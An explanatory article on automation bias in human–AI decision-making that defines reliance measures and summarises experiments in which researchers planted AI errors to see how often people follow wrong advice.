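# Automation bias in joint human-AI judgment, and whether disagreement makes people think again

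## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own evidence or contrary information. The term comes from research on cockpits and control rooms, where computers monitor instruments alongside human operators. Psychologists and computer scientists now also apply it to people who judge scans, loan applications, faces or written statements with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In all these settings the person makes the final decision, and can err by following the system when it is wrong or by overruling it when it is right. The case for leaving the final decision to a person rests largely on the hope that people can tell when the system is right and when it is wrong.

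### From the cockpit to AI advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed automation bias in an early experiment. Their paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button, a hundred in all. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid gave no prompt for six of the hundred events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did.

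Of the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call such a miss an error of omission, in which the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary information. The aided students made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six false directives. The evidence on omission is firmer because the unaided students faced the same events on the same screens and missed almost none. There was no such comparison for commission, since the unaided students received no directives.

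The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the hundred events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The 1999 paper's headline claim, that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, holds only for the events on which the aid failed. So a system can introduce new errors and still raise the total score, and a researcher who looks only at the total will miss those errors.

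In most experiments with AI advisers, the AI answers every case, so participants cannot make pure errors of omission. These errors can occur when software marks suspicious spots on a scan but leaves one unmarked. The concept of errors of commission applies directly to AI advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief without knowing that a language model had made up six of the cases in it.

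But the quality of the contrary information often does change. The flight students had infallible gauges, whereas someone deciding whether a hotel review is genuine has only their own reading of it, which makes it harder to call every acceptance of wrong advice a bias. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that if an AI's errors are random, so that nobody could detect them, and the AI does better on average than the person, then the person should follow it every time. That person would accept every wrong answer without making a reasoning error. "Bias" fits best where people had good evidence of their own, such as a gauge or a correct first judgment, and disregarded it.

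*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Older accounts attributed the bias to excessive trust or limited attention. The review found some support for these accounts, but also evidence that the bias depends on people's knowledge of AI, their professional expertise, the effort needed to check the advice, and the complexity of any accompanying explanation. Explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. The review left out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work on the subject, including the paper by Schemmer and colleagues, so it covers only part of the field.

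### Complacency, aversion and trust

Automation complacency means that people detect a system's malfunctions less well when a machine does the monitoring than when they do it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, noted that researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately, and proposed a single attention model to explain both. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction is worth keeping. A complacent operator checks the system too rarely, whereas a person showing automation bias can study a case with full attention, reach the right answer, and still abandon it when the AI disagrees.

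Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to avoid an algorithm or ignore its advice even when it is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a 1997 typology that treated "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures. Aversion is one reason people reject good advice, but they also reject it when they feel sure of a wrong answer.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what the person does with its advice. The two are only loosely related, so a trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations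 at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. On average, the flight students estimated the accuracy of the aid's directives at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, yet they still followed most of the false ones.

### The judge-advisor procedure

To record what people do with advice, researchers borrowed a method from studies of human advisers, the judge-advisor procedure. It runs as follows:

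1. The person sees a case and gives an answer, often with a rating of confidence.
2. The AI's answer appears, sometimes with an explanation or a confidence score.
3. The person gives a final answer, which may be the old one or a new one.
4. The researcher compares both of the person's answers, and the AI's, with the truth.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments on the subject and found that 20 asked participants for an answer before showing them advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that without this first answer, an observer cannot tell whether a person who agrees with correct advice changed their mind because of it or already held that view.

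Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that, unlike judge-advisor experiments, many real decisions include no independent first judgment, because the AI's recommendation is on the screen from the start. People may also stick to a first guess once they have committed to it. Reliance measured in these experiments may therefore differ from reliance on a system that shows its advice immediately.

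The method also needs a known right answer for every case, such as whether a tumour is present. A language model's reply to a request for career advice, however, may be partly right, or a matter of taste. Ibrahim and colleagues regard how to measure reliance on such replies as an open problem, as do Raees and Papangelis.

### A hundred judgments

To illustrate the measures, suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. Each is right at first in 70 cases, the AI is right in 80, and the AI's errors are independent of theirs. For each of them, the person and the AI are then both right in 56 cases, only the person is right in 14, only the AI is right in 24, and both are wrong in 6. Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree when both are wrong, so they disagree in 14 + 24 = 38 cases. Suppose also that neither Ruth nor Omar changes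 an answer that the AI shares.

Ruth switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whether or not it is right. She gives up 7 of her 14 correct answers and corrects 12 of her 24 errors, so she ends with 56 + 7 + 12 = 75 right. Omar is more discerning, keeping 11 of his 14 correct answers and correcting 18 of his 24 errors, so he ends with 56 + 11 + 18 = 85 right.

The simplest measures record how much a person relies on the AI. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switching rate covers only the cases in which there was something to decide:

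Switching rate = disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements

For numerical estimates, such as a price or an age, the counterpart is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. How far someone should move depends on how accurate the person and the adviser each are, so no single value is correct in every case.

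None of this tells whether the person followed the right advice. Appropriate reliance, in the definition of Schemmer and colleagues, means telling correct from incorrect advice case by case and acting on the difference. They measure it with a pair of ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases with first answer wrong, AI right and final answer right ÷ all cases with first answer wrong and AI right

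RSR = cases with first answer right, AI wrong and final answer right ÷ all cases with first answer right and AI wrong

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the same count case by case. A case counts in the denominator whatever the person finally does, and in the numerator only if the final answer is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) adds a summary figure, the share of all initial disagreements that end in a right final answer. Ruth scores 50% on it and Omar 76%.

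The table compares the two of them with a person who has the same first answers but follows the AI every time.

| Measure | Ruth | Omar | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Agreement with the AI | 81 | 83 | 100 |
| Switching rate | 19/38 = 50% | 21/38 = 55% | 38/38 = 100% |
| RAIR | 12/24 = 50% | 18/24 = 75% | 24/24 = 100% |
| RSR | 7/14 = 50% | 11/14 = 79% | 0/14 = 0% |

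Ruth and Omar agree with the AI almost equally often, yet Omar gets ten more cases right. With agreement in 83 cases, Omar could have got as few as 63 right, if he had given way to the AI in all the wrong cases, or as many as 91. A perfect judge of the AI's advice would get 94 right and agree with it in only 86 cases. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point with an example of ten decisions and an AI that is right in seven. A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations may get as few as four decisions right or as many as ten, depending on which seven they follow.

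In the last column, the person who never questions the AI does better than Ruth, who questions it but can't tell when it is wrong. Overruling an adviser improves the outcome only if the adviser is wrong more often than right in the cases overruled.

RAIR and RSR should be read together because a change in the system can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with similar examples had a RAIR 0.3 to 32.9% higher than people who saw only which features of the case had driven the AI's answer. Their RSR was 1.0 to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The effects are close to zero at the low ends of these ranges, but the pattern is consistent with people following the AI more often whether or not it was right.

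A single combined score for appropriate reliance can hide how often people follow wrong advice, because if an AI is right most of the time, people can raise the score just by following it more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants were no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

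RSR is also hard to estimate precisely, because it uses only the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong, 14 in a hundred here. A participant who judges twenty cases would supply fewer than three of these on average, so RSR is very rough for a single person, and researchers need many participants for a reliable estimate.

### Which errors count as over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. That sounds settled, but papers divide by different totals. The broad version takes all wrong advice:

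Over-reliance (broad) = wrong advice that matches the final answer ÷ all wrong advice

The AI is wrong in 20 of Ruth's cases. She ends up with its answer in 13 of them, the 7 in which she switched and the 6 in which she had made the same mistake herself. Her over-reliance is 65%. The narrow version takes only the cases in which the person had been right:

Over-reliance (narrow) = correct first answers given up for wrong advice ÷ all cases with first answer right and AI wrong

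This gives 7 out of 14, or 50%. When there are only two possible answers, this measure equals 1 − RSR. In their list of formulas, Raees and Papangelis instead divide by all initial disagreements, so the same 7 cases give 7/38, or 18%. The 65% and 18% figures describe the same behavior by Ruth.

The rate of under-reliance also depends on which cases are counted. Ruth rejects correct advice 12 times, which is 15% of the 80 cases in which the AI was right, but 50% of the 24 in which she needed its advice.

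The broad and narrow versions differ in whether they count shared errors, the cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, ten use the broad version and ten use the narrow one, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which excludes all cases of initial agreement. Schemmer and colleagues see a moral difference between cases where AI advice leads a person to abandon a right answer and cases where the person would have been wrong anyway. The narrow count is better for studying bias, because people can give up a correct judgment only if they made one. But it leaves out any harm that agreement itself does, as when an AI's support for a wrong answer makes a person surer of it (false confirmation). Estimating how many wrong decisions a hospital or a bank will let through requires counting the shared errors too.

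The figure of 6 shared errors assumes that Ruth's errors and the AI's are independent. If the AI failed only where Ruth also failed, they would share 20 errors, and she could not correct any of them, however carefully she handled disagreements.

### Confidence

To decide whom to believe in a disagreement, a person needs some idea of how likely their own answer is to be right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

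ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose Omar is 90% sure of 50 of his first answers and gets 40 of them right. He is 60% sure of the other 50 and gets 30 right. He is overconfident by ten points in the first group and perfectly calibrated in the second, so his ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Ruth says she is 70% sure every time and is right in 70 cases out of 100, so she is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero.

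It is also useless to her, because it gives her no hint which answers to defend. What she lacks is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a judge's correct answers from its errors. A common way to express it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half:

Sensitivity = P(confidence when right > confidence when wrong) + ½ P(the two are equal)

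A sensitivity of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means it completely separates right answers from wrong ones. Ruth's sensitivity is 0.5 and Omar's is 0.62, even though his calibration is worse.

If Omar kept his answer whenever he was 90% sure and switched to the AI's whenever he was 60% sure, he could expect to keep 8 of his 14 correct answers and fix 16 of his 24 errors. He would then get 80 right, the same as if he followed the AI every time. To reach 85, he would also have to notice when something is wrong with the AI's answer.

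## When do people follow an AI that is wrong?

Five recent papers report experiments in which researchers chose when the AI would be wrong and recorded whether people followed its advice. The participants were students and members of the public rather than radiologists or other professionals. People would have made some of the same mistakes alone, so measuring the harm from the advice requires comparing their performance with and without it.

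### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

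People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure measures over-reliance in the broad sense, but it overstates the chatbot's influence. Nobody recorded people's answers before they opened the chatbot, so the figure includes the many people who would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway.

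The group without a chatbot, which got 45.8% of the puzzles right, allows a cleaner estimate of the chatbot's effect. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right where it was set to be correct and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, or about three in ten of the answers that people would otherwise have got right. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who happened to face more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

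Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning. They regard it as broader than automation bias, which concerns particular errors. But the answers alone do not show that people stopped reasoning, because someone who copied the chatbot's answer would give the same response as someone who read its justification and found it convincing.

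In a second experiment with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). If surrender came from a lack of time to think, the limit should have made it more common.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice don't let people decline to judge when they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) included that option in the five experiments, with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so the language model they used,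 Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, and people declined 35% of the questions without it and 1% with it. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

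Across the experiments, participants with no money at stake also got fewer questions right with AI (9.2%) than without it (27.5%). In one experiment, the researchers measured these participants' confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

The advice led people to give wrong answers even to some questions they would have got right alone. If it had only led them to guess where they would have said "I don't know", the number of right answers would not have fallen. In the fourth experiment, people working alone without payment for accuracy got 28% of questions right, declined to answer 32% and got 40% wrong. With AI available, they got 11% right, declined 2% and got 87% wrong. Of the 47 percentage points of added error, 30 came from questions people would otherwise have left unanswered and 17 from questions they would have got right.

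### What payment for accuracy changes

Three of the film experiments also included groups with money at stake. Participants in these groups gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues expected the stakes to make people more cautious, but less so when AI was available. Instead, the stakes had similar, small effects on caution with and without AI.

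In the fourth experiment, people with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without money at stake. They got 16% of the questions right, compared with 11%, and declined to answer 8%, compared with 2%. People with the same stakes but no AI declined to answer 41%. At these rates, the average participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with access to the AI and about 3 cents without it.

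Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback in a third experiment, with 450 people. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group seemed much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones.

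But the people given payment and feedback also did much better on the puzzle they solved without the chatbot, getting 64.2% right compared with 42.4% in the control group. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 45.5% right, compared with 30.7% in the control group. Relative to working alone, wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 29% in the group with payment and feedback and by 28% in the control group. These estimates are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. They suggest that people with payment and feedback worked harder on every puzzle, but that wrong advice still reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion.

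### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback without payment. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the adviser, a language model, which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the adviser might be wrong but did not say that it was an AI.

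The third of their four experiments, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the model. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the model had to argue for a wrong answer. Any student it persuaded was over-relying on it in the narrow sense. Among students who were told the right answer after each conversation, 67% gave up their correct answer if the model had been right on the previous four questions, and 21% did so if it had been wrong on all four. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference within chance, so four wrong answers did not detectably make these students less likely to accept a fifth.

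Both the model's answer and its arguments influenced students. On the fifth question, 42% of those who had a conversation with the model switched answers, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line claim that a particular answer was correct.

When a person and a model disagree, the person can tell that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. If they accept the model's argument, they will count the exchange as another case in which the model was right, and will have no reason to trust it less next time. Feedback gives them a reason. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, the always-wrong model won 56% of its disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the second experiment, without feedback, its success showed no clear trend.

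People had some ability to detect bad arguments unaided. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model argued against students who got no feedback, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But students who had seen only false arguments were no more wary of the model on the fifth question, even though they had rejected some of them.

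It is unknown how often real tasks provide such feedback, but Jones and colleagues give good reasons to think that most do not. People mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, which makes errors hard for them to spot. The results of advice about diet, money or a career may take years to appear. A job application can be rejected for many reasons besides a bad cover letter, and questions about history or a quarrel with a friend may never get a definite answer.

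### When the evidence is on the screen

With film questions and reasoning puzzles, people can check the AI only against their own memory and reasoning. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers who could check it against a source. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make on this task. They scored the last seven tables, in which four of the figures were wrong.

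People caught far fewer errors when they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise them. They caught 31% of these errors, compared with 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. Not knowing the rules also led people to reject good advice. In one table, the AI's figure was right for a technical reason, but only 21% of people judged it correctly.

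Beck and colleagues varied three features of the work:

- Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Workers who had to type accepted more wrong figures.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. This made no difference to how people handled the rest.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. This made no meaningful difference either.

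The extra typing made people less willing to reject the AI's figures, whether the figures were right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% compared with 66%, but it did not differ in a statistical model that controlled for age, sex and other characteristics.

About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of its errors than sceptics did and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helped here because four of the seven figures were wrong. If the AI were right nineteen times out of twenty, sceptics would have far fewer errors to catch and many more correct figures to reject, so the result does not show that sceptics are better reviewers in general.

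The study had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused. Some people would have misread the tables anyway.

### Weaker effects in judging faces

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. The researchers showed 295 people 80 faces, half photographs of real people and half synthetic. Each face appeared beside a prediction of whether it was real or synthetic. The researchers had made up the predictions, half of which were right, and attributed them to an AI for some participants and to humans for others.

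People in the AI group gave the predicted answer for 30.5 of the 40 faces with a right prediction and 17.9 of the 40 with a wrong one. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful, but their figures do not support this. They put accuracy without guidance at 67%, based on an earlier experiment. Someone who ignored the predictions and got 67% of the faces right would match about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones, a gap of 14. The actual gap was 13. The predictions led people to give the predicted answer for four or five more faces out of 40, whether the predictions were right or wrong, much as Ruth switched to the AI's answer equally often in both cases.

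This also explains why overall accuracy, at 66%, was about the same as in the earlier experiment. Half the predictions were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The comparison is uncertain because the study had no unguided group of its own, and the earlier accuracies that the paper lists for the selected faces average 71% rather than 67%.

The source of the prediction made no detectable difference. On average, people followed 17.9 wrong predictions from the supposed AI and 16.7 from the supposed humans. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, while human advisers won 50%. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long. These results suggest that GPT-5's advantage came more from what it wrote than from any special respect for machines.

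In three of the studies it is possible to estimate what share of people's right answers disappeared when the AI was wrong:

| Task | Right without AI advice | Right when the AI was wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film details, no payment for accuracy | 27.5% | 9.2% | 67% |
| Reasoning puzzles, first experiment | 45.8% | 31.5% | 31% |
| Real or synthetic faces | 67% | 55% | 18% |

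With a baseline of 71%, the loss for faces would be 22%. The order fits the idea that people are more likely to keep their answers when they have evidence of their own. Participants could examine the faces, but many had probably never seen the films. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Is it a mistake to follow advice that is usually right?

All of these experiments made the AI wrong far more often than people would expect from a chatbot they use every day. Accepting wrong advice from an adviser who is generally better than you isn't necessarily a reasoning error, so experiments that plant errors may be measuring a habit that works well when the AI is wrong less often.

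Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, but argue that their design avoids this problem because the advice was nearly always wrong. That does not answer the objection, because whether following advice is reasonable depends on what a person can know about it, and participants never saw the model's name. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. A participant used to such models therefore had fair grounds to believe the answer on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

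The puzzle experiment escapes part of the objection, because Shaw and Nave randomised right and wrong answers and compared both with no advice. Their results can be reweighted for an AI of any accuracy *a*:

Expected share right = *a* × 71.0% + (1 − *a*) × 31.5%

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. They would get 51% right with a chatbot that is right half the time, and 67% with one that is right 90% of the time. The break-even point is an accuracy of 36%, so even a poor chatbot would raise the total. On this evidence, the objection is correct, and planted errors do give a misleading picture of the overall effect of AI advice.

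However, the calculation assumes that people would treat each wrong answer the same way no matter how rare wrong answers were. The work of Jones and colleagues makes that doubtful. When students received feedback, a perfect record raised the share who gave up a correct answer from 21% to 67%. In the experiment with GPT-5, the model's answer prevailed in 90% of final disagreements if it had been right four times before, and in 55% if it had been right twice. People working with a good AI probably make fewer mistakes overall than experiments full of errors suggest, but they may be more likely to accept any single error.

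The 67% also shows that over-reliance can occur without bias. By the fifth conversation, those students had seen the model proved right four times. Two of the four answers they had given with high confidence had been wrong, and in both cases the model had disagreed and been right. Given this evidence, it was reasonable for them to give way in the next disagreement, although doing so led to the wrong answer.

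An experiment can show bias in the strict sense only if it removes people's good reasons for following the AI, for example by letting them find out that its advice is bad. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 37 students saw the model proved wrong in all four conversations. On a fifth question, which they felt unsure about, 61% still switched to the model's answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance given their uncertainty. In the third experiment, on the question students were surest of, the figure was the 21% reported above, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from the 3% expected by chance. Seeing the model's bad record protected people well only when they had a firm view of their own.

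The other way is to show people the contrary evidence and make checking it their job, as with the gauges in the flight simulator. Believing that AI is generally accurate does not justify approving a figure that a table on the same screen contradicts. Yet in the study by Beck and colleagues, workers checking emissions data approved about a fifth of the figures that they could have corrected by reading the right cell.

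## When do people reject an AI that is right?

Someone who rejects correct advice may still have reasoned well. To judge their reasoning, we need to know how much the advice should have changed their view. Probability theory gives a benchmark for questions with two possible answers.

### How much should advice count?

Suppose someone compares two photographs and is 70% sure that they match. An AI that is right about 90% of such pairs answers "mismatch". Suppose also that both answers were equally likely beforehand, that the person's confidence is well calibrated, and that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. The odds then multiply:

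Odds of "mismatch" = (3 ÷ 7) × (9 ÷ 1) = 27 to 7

That is a probability of about 79%, so the person should switch, although the switch will be wrong about one time in five. Only someone more than 90% sure should keep their answer. At 95%, for example, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of "match".

If one answer is more common to begin with, multiplying the odds from two opinions counts that fact twice, because both opinions already reflect it. Dividing the product once by the prior odds corrects this. Suppose 65% of a set of statements are true, and a person and an AI each think a particular statement is 70% likely to be true. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 84%, but the correct figure is 75%.

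When a person and an AI tend to make the same errors, the person has more reason to switch to the AI's answer when they disagree, but less reason to trust an answer they share. In 100 cases like the photographs, the person is right in 70 and the AI in 90. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 3 cases, only the AI is right in 27, and only the person is right in 7. If both are wrong in 6 cases instead, only the AI is right in 24 and only the person is right in 4. The chance that the AI is right when they disagree then rises from 79% to 86%, while the chance that a shared answer is right falls from 95% to 92%.

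The benchmark gives the more probable answer, which is not always the one to act on. If a wrong "mismatch" does four times as much harm as a wrong "match", the person should answer "mismatch" only if its probability is at least 80%, so the 79% in the example is slightly too low.

### Distrust of the AI or faith in oneself?

People may resist good advice because they give too little weight to the AI or too much to their own judgment. Early research on algorithm aversion focused on attitudes to the algorithm. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to choose its forecasts over a human's, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

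Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the two causes in a fact-checking experiment. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% were. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities and explained this to participants.

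In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement and got 73.5% right, about the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always following the AI. But when the AI's probability was 50%, and following it was no better than chance, people got 62% right. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

This under-response could have either cause. To separate them, the researchers ran a second stage in which 2,000 people judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The analysis then had four steps:

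1. From the answers given without AI, the researchers estimated how informative people's own evidence was at each level of effort. They measured effort by time spent and use of outside sources.
2. They used this to estimate what evidence of their own people had when they could also see the AI's probability.
3. They compared that evidence with the answers people gave, which showed how much weight each source had received.
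4. They compared those weights with the best statistical combination.

The method assumes that stronger evidence for a statement always leads to a higher rating, and that everyone combines the two sources in the same way. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

People gave the AI's probability nearly the right weight but gave their own evidence far too much. In a simplified model that adds the logarithms of the odds, the AI's assessment had a weight of 0.8 and people's own evidence a weight of 1.6, whereas the odds rule gives each a weight of 1. With the experiment's weights, someone comparing photographs would overrule a 90% accurate AI once their own evidence justified more than 75% confidence. Under the odds rule, they would do so only above 90%. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting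 their underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1.

Algorithm aversion therefore explains little of the under-response here. Participants saw the true answer after every statement, so they often saw the AI err, yet they still gave it almost the right weight. They had been told in advance that its answers were probabilities, which may have made the errors easier to accept. The causes of under-response may differ between groups. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of radiologists, who gave the AI far too little weight but did not overrate their own evidence.

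The AI also reduced people's effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. They consulted outside sources for 63% of statements when they could see the AI's probability and 69% when they could not. Their evidence was little worse for the reduced effort, except on statements the AI rated as probably false. Although they checked less when the AI was confident, they gave too much weight to what they found.

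### Which decisions should people make?

If people do worse than a confident AI even when they can see its assessment, one remedy is to let the AI decide those cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy against several alternatives:

| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
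| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the work gave the best results, and showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases made no detectable improvement. The researchers calculated that a statistical formula combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities would reach 75.3%, so better teamwork could have added little. If a person must make every decision, however, showing them the AI's assessment is clearly better than withholding it.

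Under-response may reduce accuracy more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimates of how people respond to AI to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and got 86.4% of the statements right alone. They predicted that people who saw its assessments would get 83.0% right. Letting people decide only the 14% of statements where they had an advantage, with the AI deciding the rest, would give 86.7%, only slightly more than the AI alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did in 2024.

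The policy also depends on the AI's probabilities staying calibrated on new cases. It treats all errors as equally harmful, but a court or hospital may have good reasons to treat one kind as much worse, or to require a person to be accountable for the decision.

### Good advice that people leave unused

People might discount an adviser simply because they do not know how good it is. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this with 89 people in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction some of the dots were moving, and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's direction and confidence, marked a final direction, and saw the correct direction.

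Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers, which the researchers built from the participant's own record. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two differed from the participant in average confidence, and two in whether their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The last matched the participant on all three measures. A statistical model calculated the best final answer on every trial from the information available to the participant.

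Participants adjusted to the different advisers, and advice generally improved their accuracy, but they fell well short of what the model could achieve. They gave too much weight to their own directions and confidence. They also didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual trials. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) likens this to thinking that an adviser knows more on average, but not in this case.

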